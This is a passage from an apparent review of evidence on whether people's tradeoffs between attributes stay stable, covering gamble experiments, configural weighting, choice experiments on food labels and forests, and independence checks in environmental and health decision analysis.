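The bias matters for any test that asks people to name a point of indifference and then looks for changes in it, because someone whose preferences satisfy independence can still fail. The evidence for a preference for balance doesn't have this problem, because the match came from the coin being fair and not from a point of indifference that people had to name.

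Across all the checks, gambles that should have had the same cash value differed by an average of $1.08, or about 15 per cent of the higher value. The average difference was $1.13 for checks on independence between attributes and $1.03 for checks on expected utility. Much of the $1.08 therefore cannot be due to interactions between gasoline and beef.

A crude formula predicted the cash values fairly well. It added the four quantities in a gamble and halved the total, as though every gallon and every pound were worth a dollar. Its median correlation with people's cash values was 0.70. People's answers to the same questions in the first and second sessions had a median correlation of only 0.79, so the formula did nearly as well as their own earlier judgments.

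### Cash values and choices without risk

Von Winterfeldt also asked the 18 people for cash values of sure bundles. Eight valued gasoline and beef together within a dollar of the sum of their separate values, eight valued the combination at less than the sum, and two valued it at more. (His formula and his table give the index opposite signs, so these counts follow his written summary.) So even without risk, the dollar values of ten of the 18 people were not additive.

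Requiring the dollar value of a combination to equal the sum of the dollar values of its parts is stricter than requiring an additive value function, which allows the value of money to be nonlinear. But an additive function would fit the eight people who valued the combination at less than the sum only if each extra dollar were worth more to them than the last. Suppose someone values the gasoline at $8, the beef at $8 and both at $14. Under an additive value function, $14 must then be worth twice as much as $8, so the last $6 must be worth as much as the first $8. Few people would value money this way. The discount looks more like an interaction between the goods, or a habit of marking down large bundles.

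One participant in the pilot study showed how easily the value a person places on a good can be mistaken for her attitude to risk. She judged a coin toss for 10 pounds of beef or nothing to be worth only 3 pounds for certain, which seemed cautious for someone who liked gambling for gasoline and cash. But beef beyond 5 pounds was worth nothing to her, so the toss was little better than one for 5 pounds, and her answer revealed almost nothing about how she felt about risk.

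In *Violations of conjoint independence in binary choices* (2003), Li tested independence in choices between options with several attributes, rather than between gambles. Conjoint independence is another name for preferential independence. Li found violations and attributed them to a strategy called "equate-to-differentiate". Someone choosing between two flats, one slightly cheaper and the other much closer to work, may treat the rents as equal and decide by the commute. The closer flat is then at least as good on every attribute and better on one, so the choice is easy.

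On this account, changing a shared attribute should reverse a choice only when it changes which difference the person ignores. Li's results across various decision tasks supported that prediction over a rival explanation based on how transparent the choice is. If Li is right, the violations come from how people simplify choices between two options, and the same person might satisfy independence when the conditions leave that strategy unchanged. This challenges stable tradeoffs more directly than the gasoline gambles do, because a person who ignores one difference and then another has no single rate of exchange for an analyst to measure.

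### Weights that depend on relative standing

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has worked for decades on a different explanation, in which the weight of an attribute depends on how it compares with the option's other attributes. For *Multiattribute judgment* (Birnbaum, 2021), he asked 104 students in autumn 2020 how likely they would be to accept hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines, each described by its price, its side effects and the share of exposed people who still fell ill. The students judged one vaccine at a time rather than choosing between gambles, although the side effects and the protection were matters of chance.

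When one attribute was bad, the others mattered less. Birnbaum's model starts from a weighted average and then moves some weight from the vaccine's best attribute to its worst. A shift of 0.21 fitted the average ratings best. Effectiveness had a basic weight of 0.38, which fell to 0.17 when effectiveness was the vaccine's best attribute and rose to 0.59 when it was the worst.

Suppose the share of people who fall ill drops from 50 to 10 per cent. The fitted model predicts that the students' intention to accept a vaccine rises by about 4.4 points on a scale from 1 to 11 if the vaccine costs $20 and its worst side effect is a sore arm. The predicted rise is only about 1.5 points if the vaccine costs $10,000 and gives 1 per cent of recipients heart attacks. An additive model would predict the same rise in both cases. When fitted to each of the 104 students separately, the model put extra weight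 on the worst attribute for 83 of them.

Birnbaum also found that each attribute had less effect when the description included more of the others, which suggests that people average rather than add. This finding is compatible with an additive value function if every option lists the same attributes and the weights are fixed, because the average is then a sum divided by a constant. Weights that shift can cast doubt on the additive function.

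But an interaction in ratings may come only from the rating scale. In 1977 Norman asked people how likely they would be to take a bus, given its price, the distance to the stop, the number of stops and the times of service. One unfavourable attribute reduced the effect of the rest, much as with the vaccines. Norman fitted the answers with a geometric average, whose logarithm is a weighted sum, so an additive value function would rank the bus services in the same order. In his model, the tradeoff between any two attributes does not depend on the levels of the others.

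Birnbaum had tried to rule out this kind of explanation in 1974, in experiments on how much people would like someone described by two adjectives. One bad trait reduced the effect of the other trait. The pattern persisted when people rated dislike instead of liking, used a 20-point scale, or drew lines instead of giving numbers. People also judged the difference in likeableness between an understanding person and an obnoxious one to be about twice as large when both were loyal as when both were malicious.

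These judgments are evidence against difference independence, since the same improvement in one trait felt larger when the other trait was good. They don't show that tradeoffs changed, because tradeoffs can stay the same even when strength of preference varies.

Birnbaum, Thompson and Bean (1997), in *Testing Interval Independence Versus Configural Weighting Using Judgments of Strength of Preference*, applied the same test to money gambles. They asked 100 students how much they would pay to exchange one even-chance gamble for another. The students offered an average of $44 to replace a gamble for $8 or $100 with one for $74 or $100, but only $24 to replace a gamble for $8 or $6 with one for $74 or $6. Both exchanges raise one prize from $8 to $74, but the first raises the gamble's lower prize and the second raises its higher prize.

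Extra weight on the lower prize would explain the difference. Ordinary expected utility could also explain it in principle, because paying a given sum hurts less when the other prize is $100 than when it is $6. But it doesn't explain the results from a separate group of 57 students, who paid nothing and only rated how strongly they preferred one gamble. Their preferences were also stronger when the shared prize was $100. Of the 57, 31 gave higher average ratings when it was $100 than when it was $6, and only 6 gave lower ones.

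Changing the judge's role can reverse the interaction. In 1979 Birnbaum and Stegner gave people several estimates of a used car's value. When people judged the most a buyer should pay, the lower estimates carried more weight. When they judged the least a seller should accept, the interaction reversed in all 11 tests. A distorted response scale is unlikely to explain the reversal, since both judgments were prices.

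Stronger evidence comes from choices that reverse when a shared part changes. For example, a person judging gambles with three equally likely prizes might give the lowest prize a weight of 3, the middle one 2 and the highest 1. That person would prefer ($2, $40, $44), with a weighted average of $21.67, to ($2, $10, $98), with an average of $20.67. If $108 replaces the $2 in both gambles, the averages become $52.67 and $55.67. The preference reverses because the shared prize moves from lowest to highest, which changes the weights of the other two.

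No sum of separate terms for the three prizes can allow this, whatever the shape of the terms. Birnbaum counts more than 40 studies with similar violations, some based on prices and others on direct choices. These violations are strong evidence against expected utility for money gambles, but they are relevant to tradeoffs between attributes only if people treat an option's attributes as they treat a gamble's prizes.

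An experiment by Birnbaum and Zimmermann in 1998 came closer to that case. People named buying prices for investments based on several advisers' predictions, so the outcomes were uncertain, but the information came in separate parts, as attributes do. The weights estimated from one experiment correctly predicted the pattern of violations of joint independence (another name for preferential independence) in the next.

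The vaccine weights imply a similar reversal between a $20 vaccine that leaves 40 per cent of exposed people ill and a $10,000 vaccine that leaves 30 per cent ill. If both gave 1 per cent of recipients heart attacks, the fitted model would rate the expensive one about 0.4 of a point higher. If both caused nothing worse than sore arms, it would rate the cheaper one about 0.3 higher. The tradeoff between price and effectiveness would then depend on side effects, which no additive model allows. But these gaps are about as large as the model's typical error of 0.31, so the predicted reversal would need a direct test.

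## Willingness to pay that shifts with other attributes

Economists and market researchers often measure tradeoffs in money, and a few have measured how much people will pay for one attribute at different levels of another. If that amount changes while the value of a dollar stays the same, no additive value function can describe the preferences. The studies found clear shifts for some pairs of attributes and none for others.

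### From choices to money values

In a choice experiment, people choose among options described by their attributes, usually including price. In *Local is the New Organic*, Meas, Hu and colleagues (2013) surveyed residents of Kentucky and Ohio by post in late 2008 and analysed 1,883 people's answers. Each question described two jars of blackberry jam, priced between $3 and $5, and the respondent picked one jar or neither. The jars differed in brand, organic label, health claim, place of production and endorsement by a fictitious association of small family farms. Everyone answered three questions, and the pairs of jars varied from person to person.

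A statistical model then works out how much each attribute contributed to the choices. Let A be 1 if a jar has an organic label and 0 if it doesn't, let B do the same for a logo showing that the jam comes from the home state, and let p be the price. The jar's score is

V = β₁A + β₂B + β₁₂AB + βₚp,

plus similar terms for the other attributes. The model takes the chance of choosing jar j to be exp(Vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ), where the sum covers everything on offer, including buying nothing. A higher score makes a choice more likely but not certain. The analyst looks for the coefficients that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

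Willingness to pay for the organic label is the price rise that would cancel its appeal. The label adds β₁ + β₁₂B to the score, and each extra dollar adds βₚ, which is negative. So

willingness to pay for A = −(β₁ + β₁₂B) / βₚ.

If the interaction coefficient β₁₂ is zero, the label is worth the same on every jar. For a "100% organic" seal, Meas and colleagues estimated β₁ at 0.465 and β₁₂, its interaction with the state logo, at 0.351. The price coefficient varied across people, with a median of −2.065. At that median, the seal is worth 0.465/2.065, or 23 cents, on a jar with no claim about where it was made. On a jar with the state logo, it is worth (0.465 + 0.351)/2.065, or 40 cents.

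Price enters the score linearly, so an extra dollar changes the score by the same amount for a $3 jar as for a $5 one. Engel and Wellman make the same assumption in their auctions. Under this assumption, a non-zero β₁₂ means mutual preferential independence fails.

### Organic jam and animal-friendly pork

The organic labels did not interact with every claim about origin in the same way. The estimates imply these values for a respondent with the median sensitivity to price:

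| | No claim about origin | State logo | "Ohio Valley" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% organic | 23¢ | 40¢ | −2¢ |
| At least 95% organic | 17¢ | 14¢ | 4¢ |
| Made with organic blackberries | 22¢ | 20¢ | −2¢ |

The 100% seal gained value when combined with the state logo, but all three organic labels lost most or all of their value when combined with a claim that the jam came from the Ohio Valley, a loosely defined region covering parts of several states.

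The estimates are less certain than they look in the table. The model contained 15 interactions between organic labels and places, including three smaller regions within each state. Only three were significant at the 5 per cent level, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. These included the gain from the state logo and the loss for "made with organic blackberries" in the Ohio Valley. Meas and colleagues warned that few jars carried any particular pair of labels. They also looked for interactions between the state logo and the regional claims, and between the small-farm endorsement and the other labels, but found none and dropped those terms.

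Akaichi, Glenk and Revoredo-Giha (2016), in *Substitutes or Complements?*, designed their experiment to estimate the interaction between every pair of labels on a pack of pork. In April 2014, 120 Edinburgh shoppers each chose eight times between four packs and buying nothing. A pack could have any combination of the animal-friendly, organic, local and low-fat labels, and cost between £3.19 and £5.29.

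The shoppers would pay about £2.23 extra for an animal-friendly label if the pork was not local, but only £1.65 if it was, a drop of about a quarter. (Akaichi and colleagues quote a premium of £0.97 and a discount of £0.15, but they coded a label as 1 and its absence as −1. Adding a label therefore changes the code by 2, and the figures here account for that.) Premiums this large on a pack costing around £4 suggest that people overstated what they would pay, so the proportions are a better guide than the amounts in pounds. Akaichi and colleagues suggest that the premium may drop because shoppers already expected Scottish pigs to be well treated.

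The paper estimates the model twice, once in units of utility and once directly in money. In both versions, animal welfare, local origin and low fat each reduced the value of the other two. Organic and low fat did not interact in either. The results for organic and local pork are harder to interpret because the positive interaction was significant only in the money version, and the paper calls the two labels complementary in one place and independent in another.

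### Cars in the forest

The clearest example is *The importance of second-order interactions in a forest choice experiment* (Giergiczny, Riera and colleagues, 2011), a survey of residents of Catalonia about a plan to extend forest from 40 to 50 per cent of the region. Versions of the plan differed in whether the new forests would be open to cars, picnics and mushroom picking, how much carbon dioxide they would absorb, how long they would keep the soil productive, and what each resident would have to pay, from €5 to €20 a year. Interviewers visited two samples of 400 people at home, and each person made four choices between two versions of the plan and no plan.

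One sample answered questions designed to separate the interactions from the main effects, which are the effects of changing one attribute at a time. In the units of the score V, permission to picnic or pick mushrooms was worth the following:

| | Forests without cars | Forests with cars | Model without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom picking | 0.780 | −0.028 | 0.393 |
| Picnics | 0.453 | 0.069 | 0.286 |

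Willingness to pay is a score divided by the size of the cost coefficient, which is the same with or without cars. Because the score for mushroom picking disappears once cars can enter the forest, willingness to pay for it does too. The model without interactions gives a value about halfway between those with and without cars, which is too low for forests without cars and too high for forests with them.

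The interaction also affects what people would pay to keep cars out. A ban on cars is worth 0.264 units where visitors can neither picnic nor pick mushrooms, and 1.456 units, more than five times as much, where they can do both. The smaller figure is imprecise, so the exact ratio means little, but two statistically significant interactions support the increase. In the second sample, the value of mushroom picking also fell from clearly positive to slightly negative when cars were present, although that sample's questions were not designed to isolate interactions.

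In *A choice modelling case study on climate change involving two-way interactions*, Riera, Giergiczny and colleagues (2012) reported similar results for Spanish shrubland, described by plant cover, erosion and fire risk. Two of the three possible interactions between these attributes were significant, and including them significantly changed the attributes' estimated money values.

### Programmes valued together and apart

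Researchers using contingent valuation ask people what they would pay for a described change, often a public project with no market price. To value a package of projects, analysts sometimes value each one as if it were the only change, then add the results. The total is right only if the value of each project does not depend on whether the others go ahead.

In *Valuing Complex Policies Using Contingent Valuation*, Hoehn (1990) tested this with a survey in Chicago in 1980 and 1981. Respondents looked at photographs and said what they would pay for clearer air over Chicago and around the Grand Canyon. Hoehn fitted the answers with formulas that let each improvement raise, lower or not affect the value of the other. Some standard economic formulas would not have worked because they force goods to be substitutes.

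In one of his formulas, the two improvements had an interaction of −$42.60, with a standard error of $13.90. For an average respondent, doubling air quality in one place alone is worth about $93 at the Grand Canyon and about $169 in Chicago, but doubling it in both is worth $219. Adding the separate values therefore overstates the package by about a fifth. The Grand Canyon improvement is worth $93 if Chicago's air stays as it is, but only $50 if Chicago's air improves too. A second formula, which fitted the answers better, also gave a significant negative interaction.

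Cummings, Ganderton and McGuckin (1994), in *Substitution Effects in CVM Values*, likewise found that substitutes significantly affected willingness to pay for an environmental programme, and suggested that the set of possible substitutes is very large. But programmes aren't always substitutes. Hailu, Adamowicz and Boxall (2000), in *Complements, Substitutes, Budget Constraints and Valuation*, asked about three conservation programmes in Alberta, reminding respondents of the other programmes and of their budgets. Two of the programmes appeared to be complements, each worth more alongside the other, and the remaining combinations showed no sign of substitution.

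### How much interactions explain

Market researchers have often left interactions out because main effects explain most choices. Sawtooth Software, which makes programs for conjoint analysis (inferring the worth of attributes from judgments of whole products), says main effects capture "the vast majority of variance". A common estimate is that interactions between pairs of attributes explain 6 to 10 per cent of the variation. Giergiczny and colleagues trace this estimate to research on linear models published in 1974, and doubt that it applies to models of choice, which are far from linear. In the shrubland study, interactions accounted for more than 20 per cent of what the model explained.

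Interactions can add little to a model's fit and still change willingness to pay substantially. In the Catalan sample designed to reveal interactions, adding them accounted for only about 14 per cent of the model's improvement in fit over one with constants alone. Yet with them included, mushroom picking had no value in forests with cars. The main effects explain so much partly because they absorb the average of an interaction. The model without interactions values mushroom picking at about half of what it is worth in forests without cars, and that value predicts choices fairly well across all the forests. As with the disk drives, a model that fits well overall can still mislead someone deciding about one particular forest.

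### Designs that hide interactions

Few published studies could have detected an interaction between attributes. Giergiczny and colleagues reviewed 36 choice-modelling papers published in seven environmental and economics journals in 2009. Only six reported designs that could estimate interactions between pairs of attributes, and only one of those reported testing any.

The difficulty begins when a researcher chooses which forests to ask about. Three yes-or-no attributes make eight possible forests, and the researcher might ask about only four to save effort. Suppose people value mushroom picking at €10 in a forest without cars and €0 in a forest with cars, and care about nothing else.

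| Cars | Mushroom picking | Picnics | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | €0 |
| No | Yes | No | €10 |
| Yes | No | No | €0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | €0 |

The selection looks balanced, since each attribute is present in two of the four forests and any two attributes appear in all four of their combinations. But an additive model fits these values perfectly, with a base of €5, plus €5 for mushroom picking, minus €5 each for cars and picnics. The researcher would conclude that there is no interaction and that people would pay €5 to avoid picnics, even though they don't care about picnics.

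This happens because picnics occur in exactly those forests where cars and mushroom picking are both present or both absent, so the effect of picnics cannot be separated from the interaction between the other two attributes. A larger sample would not help, since more people would be answering the same four questions. Asking about the other four forests would expose the mistake, because the additive model values a forest with none of the three attributes at €5, while people value it at €0.

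Separating interactions from main effects takes more questions. Giergiczny and colleagues needed 16 pairs of forests to estimate main effects only and 64 to include interactions. Each person still made only four choices, but the researchers had to prepare 16 versions of the questionnaire instead of four. The jam survey used randomly drawn pairs instead of fixed combinations, which spread the answers thinly over 3,600 possible jars. It could in principle detect interactions between labels, but it had little data on each interaction.

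In simulations Lusk and Norwood reported in 2005, a design limited to main effects often recovered willingness to pay accurately even though interactions were present. Carson and colleagues objected in 2009 that the simulated interactions were only a fifth to a tenth as large as the main effects, so the simulated preferences were already nearly additive. In the Catalan forests, by contrast, the interaction between cars and mushroom picking was slightly larger than the main effect it cancelled. Giergiczny and colleagues also describe a 2006 study by Yu and colleagues, which found that when interactions influence choices, designs that allow for them predict better, even if the researcher's prior guesses about the interactions are completely wrong.

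Product designers face the same problem when they show people pictures of possible shapes. Sylcott, Michalek and Cagan (2013) ran preliminary tests in three such studies and found that interactions could be significant or negligible, depending on people's preferences and on how the researcher divided the shape into attributes. They recommended random combinations over the efficient fixed selections that many researchers use. A published model may therefore lack interaction terms because the researcher never looked for interactions or could not have found them.

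### Income, satiation and differences between people

Some shifts in willingness to pay are consistent with an additive value function, because the value of a dollar can change. Someone who has paid for one improvement has less money left for the next, so if the function has a curved term for money, they may be willing to pay less for two improvements together than the sum of what they would pay for each alone. Longo, Hoyos and Markandya, in *Sequence Effects in the Valuation of Multiple Environmental Programs*, note that economic theory predicts such changes when each programme is added to the earlier ones.

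The effect may be too small to explain Hoehn's figures. Suppose that each dollar a person pays hurts by a fixed percentage more than the one before. For an additive function to fit the figures, the last dollar of the $219 would have to hurt about two and a half times as much as the first. That is hard to believe of a household with an ordinary income, but easier to believe if survey respondents think only about the money they would normally spend on the environment. Randall and Hoehn (1993), in *Embedding Effects in Contingent Valuation*, argue that something like this happens because a short interview leaves little time to rearrange a whole household budget.

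Randall and Hoehn also show, without using a valuation survey, that a good's value can fall sharply when it comes later in a sequence. Using a model of food purchases by households in the Dominican Republic, they found that an 80 per cent cut in the price of rice would be worth 23.3 pesos if rice was the first of ten foods to become cheaper and 14.8 pesos if it was the last, a fall of 36 per cent. Such falls reflect both limited budgets and substitution between goods, so they are not a clean test of additivity. But they show that survey respondents are not necessarily making a mistake when they give an item a lower value later in a sequence.

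Some results don't fit that explanation well. Toronto residents said they would pay almost as much to preserve fishing in the lakes of one small part of Ontario as in all the lakes in the province. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, suggest that respondents had no well-defined money value for the lakes. If so, they had no stable tradeoff that the number of lakes could change, and their answers are not evidence about interactions between attributes.

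Limited income is a poor explanation for the results of the choice experiments, because the sums were small and the price varied separately from the other attributes. It also cannot explain complements, such as the Alberta programmes or the 100% organic seal next to a state logo, where people would pay more for one item when it came with the other. Having less money left would make them pay less for the second item.

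Shoppers may instead become satiated with the product as a whole, so that someone who already likes a pack of pork has little use for another reason to like it. This fits much of the Edinburgh study, where animal welfare, local origin and low fat were the three most valued labels and the reductions were largest between them, but it does not fit the positive interaction between organic and local. Such satiation does not affect the tradeoffs among the labels, but it does change the tradeoff between each label and money, so an additive model that includes price is still wrong.

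If satiation applied to the whole deal, including price, every tradeoff could be stable and the interaction would reflect only a change of scale. Price would then also interact with the labels, but the jam, pork and forest models all leave out interactions with price, so they cannot be used to test this. Neither kind of satiation explains the Catalan forests. People thought cars made a forest worse, so satiation would make mushroom picking worth more in forests with cars, but it was worth nothing there. A change of scale could produce that result only if people also stopped caring about the cost of any forest that allowed cars.

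Differences between people can also look like interactions. For example, half of all shoppers might be willing to pay £1 extra for either of two labels and £2 for both, when a jar costs 80p more than plain jam is worth to them. They would buy the jar if it had at least one label. If the other half never buy it, sales are zero without a label and 50 per cent with one or both. In a model that gives everyone the same tastes, the second label will appear to add nothing, although every shopper who wants the labels values them additively.

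This may be why Sawtooth Software finds that most studies with separate estimates for each person don't need interactions. In the jam survey, when Meas and colleagues assumed that everyone had the same tastes, the state logo seemed to increase the value of all three organic labels, although the evidence for one was weak. When they let tastes vary, only the gain for the 100% seal remained. But they then found several negative interactions between organic labels and regions that had not appeared in the simpler model's results, so differences between people can hide interactions as well as create them.

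An average can also hide the fact that two attributes interact positively for some people and negatively for others. In the Edinburgh study, the interaction between animal-friendly and organic labels was slightly negative on average but varied considerably between shoppers. If it follows a bell curve, as the model assumes, the two labels made each other more valuable for about a third of the shoppers.

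## Independence in applied decision analysis and health valuation

Analysts who advise on rivers, water supplies or medical care seldom report testing whether their clients' tradeoffs are stable. Those who raise the question usually describe a weighted average of scores and ask clients whether it suits them. River experts, officials and people involved in childbirth have often said that it does not. Their answers are evidence against averaging the scores the analyst has collected, but it is less clear whether they also mean that tradeoffs change, because the scores usually measure strength of preference. Health researchers have run more formal tests, mostly of the independence conditions for gambles.

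### How often analysts report a check

Smith and Dyer wrote their article after disagreeing about a 1998 application. Parnell and colleagues had scored 43 proposed air and space systems for the US Air Force on 134 attributes and added the results, saying only that they had used "standard decision analysis techniques". Smith and Dyer found many papers that explain no more than that. Others, including one on procurement auctions, give mutual preferential independence as the reason for adding but don't mention difference independence, which analysts also assume when they score each attribute by itself. They also name three applications that do deal with strength of preference. Smith and Dyer picked all of these as examples, so their article doesn't show how common each practice is.

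An analyst can avoid assuming difference independence by building each attribute's curve from tradeoffs with another attribute. Smith and Dyer know of only one application, Roche's, that did this, and they doubt that even his participants kept the second attribute in mind.

*International lessons in new methods for grading and integrating cost effectiveness evidence* summarises a review of health applications by Peacock and colleagues. Nine of the applications used an additive model, one used an exponential model, and one used a variant of the multiplicative model. In three others, the analysts did not state which model they used. Peacock and colleagues found that analysts rarely justified their choice of model.

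*Incorporating MCDA into HTA* (2018) is about health technology assessment, in which agencies decide which drugs and devices are worth paying for. Additive models are by far the most common there, and many applications violate the independence these models require. Suppose a scheme gives a drug points for the severity of the disease it treats and more points for how well it works. A useless drug would still earn points for treating a deadly disease. Most people would care about severity only if the drug worked, so the tradeoff they would make between money and severity changes with the drug's effectiveness.

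Reichert, Niederberger and colleagues (2019) suggest that additive models remain popular because they are simple, need the fewest questions, and have software that is easy to find. They also suggest that analysts find independence appealing and can make it more plausible by choosing suitable attributes.

### River experts and the weighted average

Langhans and Lienert (2016), in *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, tested whether experts on river rehabilitation would accept four shortcuts that analysts often take: using only a few objectives, drawing value functions as straight lines, combining scores by a weighted average, and assuming that people are neutral towards risk. The test case was the lower Wigger, a Swiss trout river. Engineers had straightened its banks and cleared most of the vegetation from them.

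Langhans and Lienert interviewed five river ecologists and a hydraulic engineer in two rounds, with each interview lasting two to five hours. In the first round, the experts listed the objectives and attributes they considered essential. In the second, they supplied value functions and weights, and chose how to combine the scores. Three also answered questions about risk.

The experts rejected all four shortcuts, but three of the four have nothing to do with independence:

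- They wanted between 54 and 93 objectives, measured by 37 to 61 attributes, where earlier projects had used about five to ten.
- They drew curves for 81 per cent of the value functions. The fish ecologist, for example, valued the first 300 adult nase (a river fish) as much as the next 1,700.
- None of the three experts asked about risk was neutral. All were cautious when the river was in a poor or a good state, and one was willing to gamble when it was in a moderate state.

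An additive value function can have any number of attributes and curves of any shape, and it leaves attitudes to risk open.

The remaining shortcut was the weighted average. The experts arranged their objectives in a hierarchy. Attribute scores fed into narrow objectives such as flow diversity, those fed into broader ones, and the physical, chemical and biological states combined into one score for the river. Wherever scores were combined, an expert could choose a weighted average or a multiplicative rule, which multiplies terms for the separate objectives instead of adding them. Langhans and Lienert explained the options with drawings.

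| | Choices | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the hierarchy | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Physical state | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Chemical state | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Biological state | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Total | 49 | 37 | 12 |

The hydraulic engineer chose the average every time, which accounts for eight of the 12 additive choices. Langhans and Lienert assumed another themselves, so the five ecologists chose an average only three times in 40.

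Their stated reason was that the objectives depend on one another. Two ecologists used the multiplicative rule at the top of the hierarchy because they saw the physical, chemical and biological states as strongly connected. The fish ecologist disagreed and used an average there, arguing that polluted water may have no visible effect on the fish. A fifth expert gave the biological state all the weight and so needed no rule at the top. The engineer agreed that an average is mathematically wrong when preferences for objectives depend on one another, but preferred it for practical work because it is more transparent and harder to manipulate.

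"Strongly connected" could refer to a causal link or to a preference. Polluted water may kill fish, and an additive model can account for this because the predicted scores for both water and fish will fall. Alternatively, clean water may be worth less to the ecologist when there are no fish, which is a failure of independence. Edwards distinguished between these when he discussed coastal developments that bring both visitors and traffic. The ecologists' published reasons do not show which they meant, so some of them may have rejected the average because of the causal link.

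Langhans and Lienert offer a different argument against averaging. If the fish are in a very bad state and the animals on the river bed are in a very good one, an equally weighted average puts biodiversity in the middle. Experts may not accept that good scores can offset a very bad one. *Multi-criteria decision support for the management of freshwater ecosystems* (2016) also rejects averages for ecological objectives that complement each other. This is a reason for experts to reject the average, but Langhans and Lienert report hearing a different one from them.

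The experts agreed less about what should replace the additive rule. The multiplicative rule needs an extra number, the synergy factor, which sets how far the result departs from an average, with a factor of 1 giving the average. When several experts gave a factor for the same junction, their answers differed by 0.4 or more in 11 of 27 cases, while their weights differed that much in only 12 of 85. Langhans and Lienert suspect that the experts had no settled opinions about synergy because none of them had used the multiplicative rule before.

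Detailed interviews are also expensive. Langhans and Lienert estimated that a full analysis for the Töss, a mid-sized Swiss river, would cost about 100,000 Swiss francs, a fifth of the 500,000 francs spent on rehabilitating it. For a 6-million-franc project on the larger Thur, the share would be 3 to 6 per cent.

### What rejecting an average implies

Langhans and Lienert asked the river experts about strength of preference, for example which middle level of an attribute made the improvement from worst to middle as valuable as the improvement from middle to best. The experts declined to average the resulting scores. Averaging such scores is right only under difference independence, so the experts' choices are evidence against that condition.

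Multiplicative models are weaker evidence of changing tradeoffs. When a model multiplies attributes at a single junction, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the tradeoffs stay stable, as in Smith and Dyer's formula for the value of a life.

A whole hierarchy can behave differently. Suppose an expert scores a river's physical state as the average of its flow and its banks, then multiplies that by its biological state. Improving the flow from 0.2 to 0.6 has these effects:

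- If the banks score 0.2, the physical state doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, which makes up for a loss of half the biological score.
- If the banks score 1, the physical state rises from 0.6 to 0.8, which makes up for a loss of only a quarter.

The tradeoff between flow and biology now depends on the banks, so no additive value function can rank these rivers. Hierarchies generally have this effect when the synergy factor varies between junctions. The ecologists' choices are therefore only indirect evidence of changing tradeoffs, which follow from the arithmetic of the rules they picked.

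Reichert and colleagues had a similar experience when they asked Swiss federal and cantonal officials and environmental consultants to judge the physical condition of lake shores. The resulting value functions were strongly non-additive. Some were not concave, so a shore midway between two others could be worth less than the average of the two. Reichert and colleagues conclude that analysts should test for additivity during the interviews. They point out that the people being advised choose the attributes, and the analyst must then find a function that fits those people's preferences.

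### Childbirth and the meaning of compensation

Wyss, Lienert and Aubry (2026), in *Evaluating childbirth options for women with obesity*, applied the same methods to medical care. They compared vaginal and caesarean births for women who had no compelling medical need for a caesarean. Some options included continuous care from a midwife the woman already knew. They assessed the options against eight goals, ranging from avoiding complications to keeping costs low, and used data from 22,464 Swiss births to help predict how well each option would meet them.

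Wyss and colleagues interviewed a woman with obesity, a midwife and an obstetrician for two to three hours each. The researchers used drawings to explain that in an additive model, good performance on one goal can fully make up for poor performance on another. All three interviewees rejected that assumption, as did the three experts who helped to build an index of maternal complications.

Wyss and colleagues therefore used a power mean. They raised each score to the power 0.2, took the weighted average, and raised the result to the fifth power. With two equally important goals, scores of 0.1 and 0.9 give a total of 0.34, while two scores of 0.5 give 0.5. An ordinary average is 0.5 in both cases, so the power mean penalises a very low score.

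This model is non-additive only on its own scale. Raising every total to the fifth power does not change the order of the options, so the analysts could skip that step and rank them by a weighted sum of the adjusted scores. That sum is an additive value function, so tradeoffs under it are stable. The interviews are evidence that the three people would not average the scores as measured, but not that any tradeoff changed.

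The word "fully" may also have made the additive model sound less reasonable than it is. An additive value function can fall so steeply near the worst level of a goal that no improvement on other goals makes up for the loss. Someone who believes nothing could compensate for a serious injury to the baby can therefore reject the description and still have additive preferences.

The choice of model made little difference to the advice. With an ordinary average, vaginal birth was generally still the best option for all three people, though its advantage over caesarean birth was less clear.

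### Vetoes and tradeoff questions

A person who sets a minimum acceptable level for an attribute departs from additivity more sharply. *Comparing multi-criteria decision analysis and integrated assessment* (2017) describes a study of long-term water supply planning with ten stakeholders, some of whom set such veto levels. A veto could apply to one objective, a branch of the hierarchy or the whole option. Suppose a stakeholder considers any plan with unsafe water worthless. They care about cost and reliability when the water is safe, but have no preference between two unsafe plans, however much their costs differ. Their preferences over cost therefore depend on safety, which violates preferential independence.

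The analyst can easily handle a veto on the whole option by removing the unacceptable plans and using an additive model for the rest. A veto on one branch is harder to handle because, if it makes the whole branch worthless, improvements to the other attributes in that branch no longer count, even though the plan may still be acceptable overall.

The most direct way to find out whether tradeoffs change is to ask about them. An analyst who assumes a simple model usually asks one tradeoff question per pair of attributes. Haag and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying non-additive multi-attribute value functions based on uncertain indifference statements*, proposed asking several, at different levels of the attributes. For example, an expert might state how much fish life would have to improve to make up for a given decline in insect life, first in a fairly natural river and then in a degraded one.

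People cannot answer such questions exactly, so the method treats each answer as approximate. It fits several candidate value functions to the answers, estimates how uncertain each fit is, and assesses whether the answers require a non-additive function. Haag and colleagues tried it with four experts who judged the ecological state of Swiss rivers and concluded that non-additive functions were worth considering.

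This is more direct evidence about tradeoffs than a choice between two rules. But an additive value function allows the rate of exchange between fish and insects to vary with the starting levels of each, so only a change caused by a third attribute would show that independence fails.

Most of these checks come from Swiss researchers who have often worked together and share an interest in alternatives to averaging. Their results are consistent but do not show how often clients elsewhere would reject an average.

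### Quality and length of life

Health economists describe a health state by its level on several dimensions, such as mobility, pain and mood. A scoring system assigns each state one number, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Multiplying that number by the years a person spends in the state gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which health agencies use to compare treatments. Ten years in a state that scores 0.6 count as six QALYs.

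This multiplication relies on assumptions about how people value quality and length of life together. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (2026) lists mutual utility independence as one of the standard assumptions and notes that many of them are still debated. Mutual utility independence here means that a person's preferences over gambles on length of life do not depend on their state of health, and their preferences over gambles on state of health do not depend on length of life.

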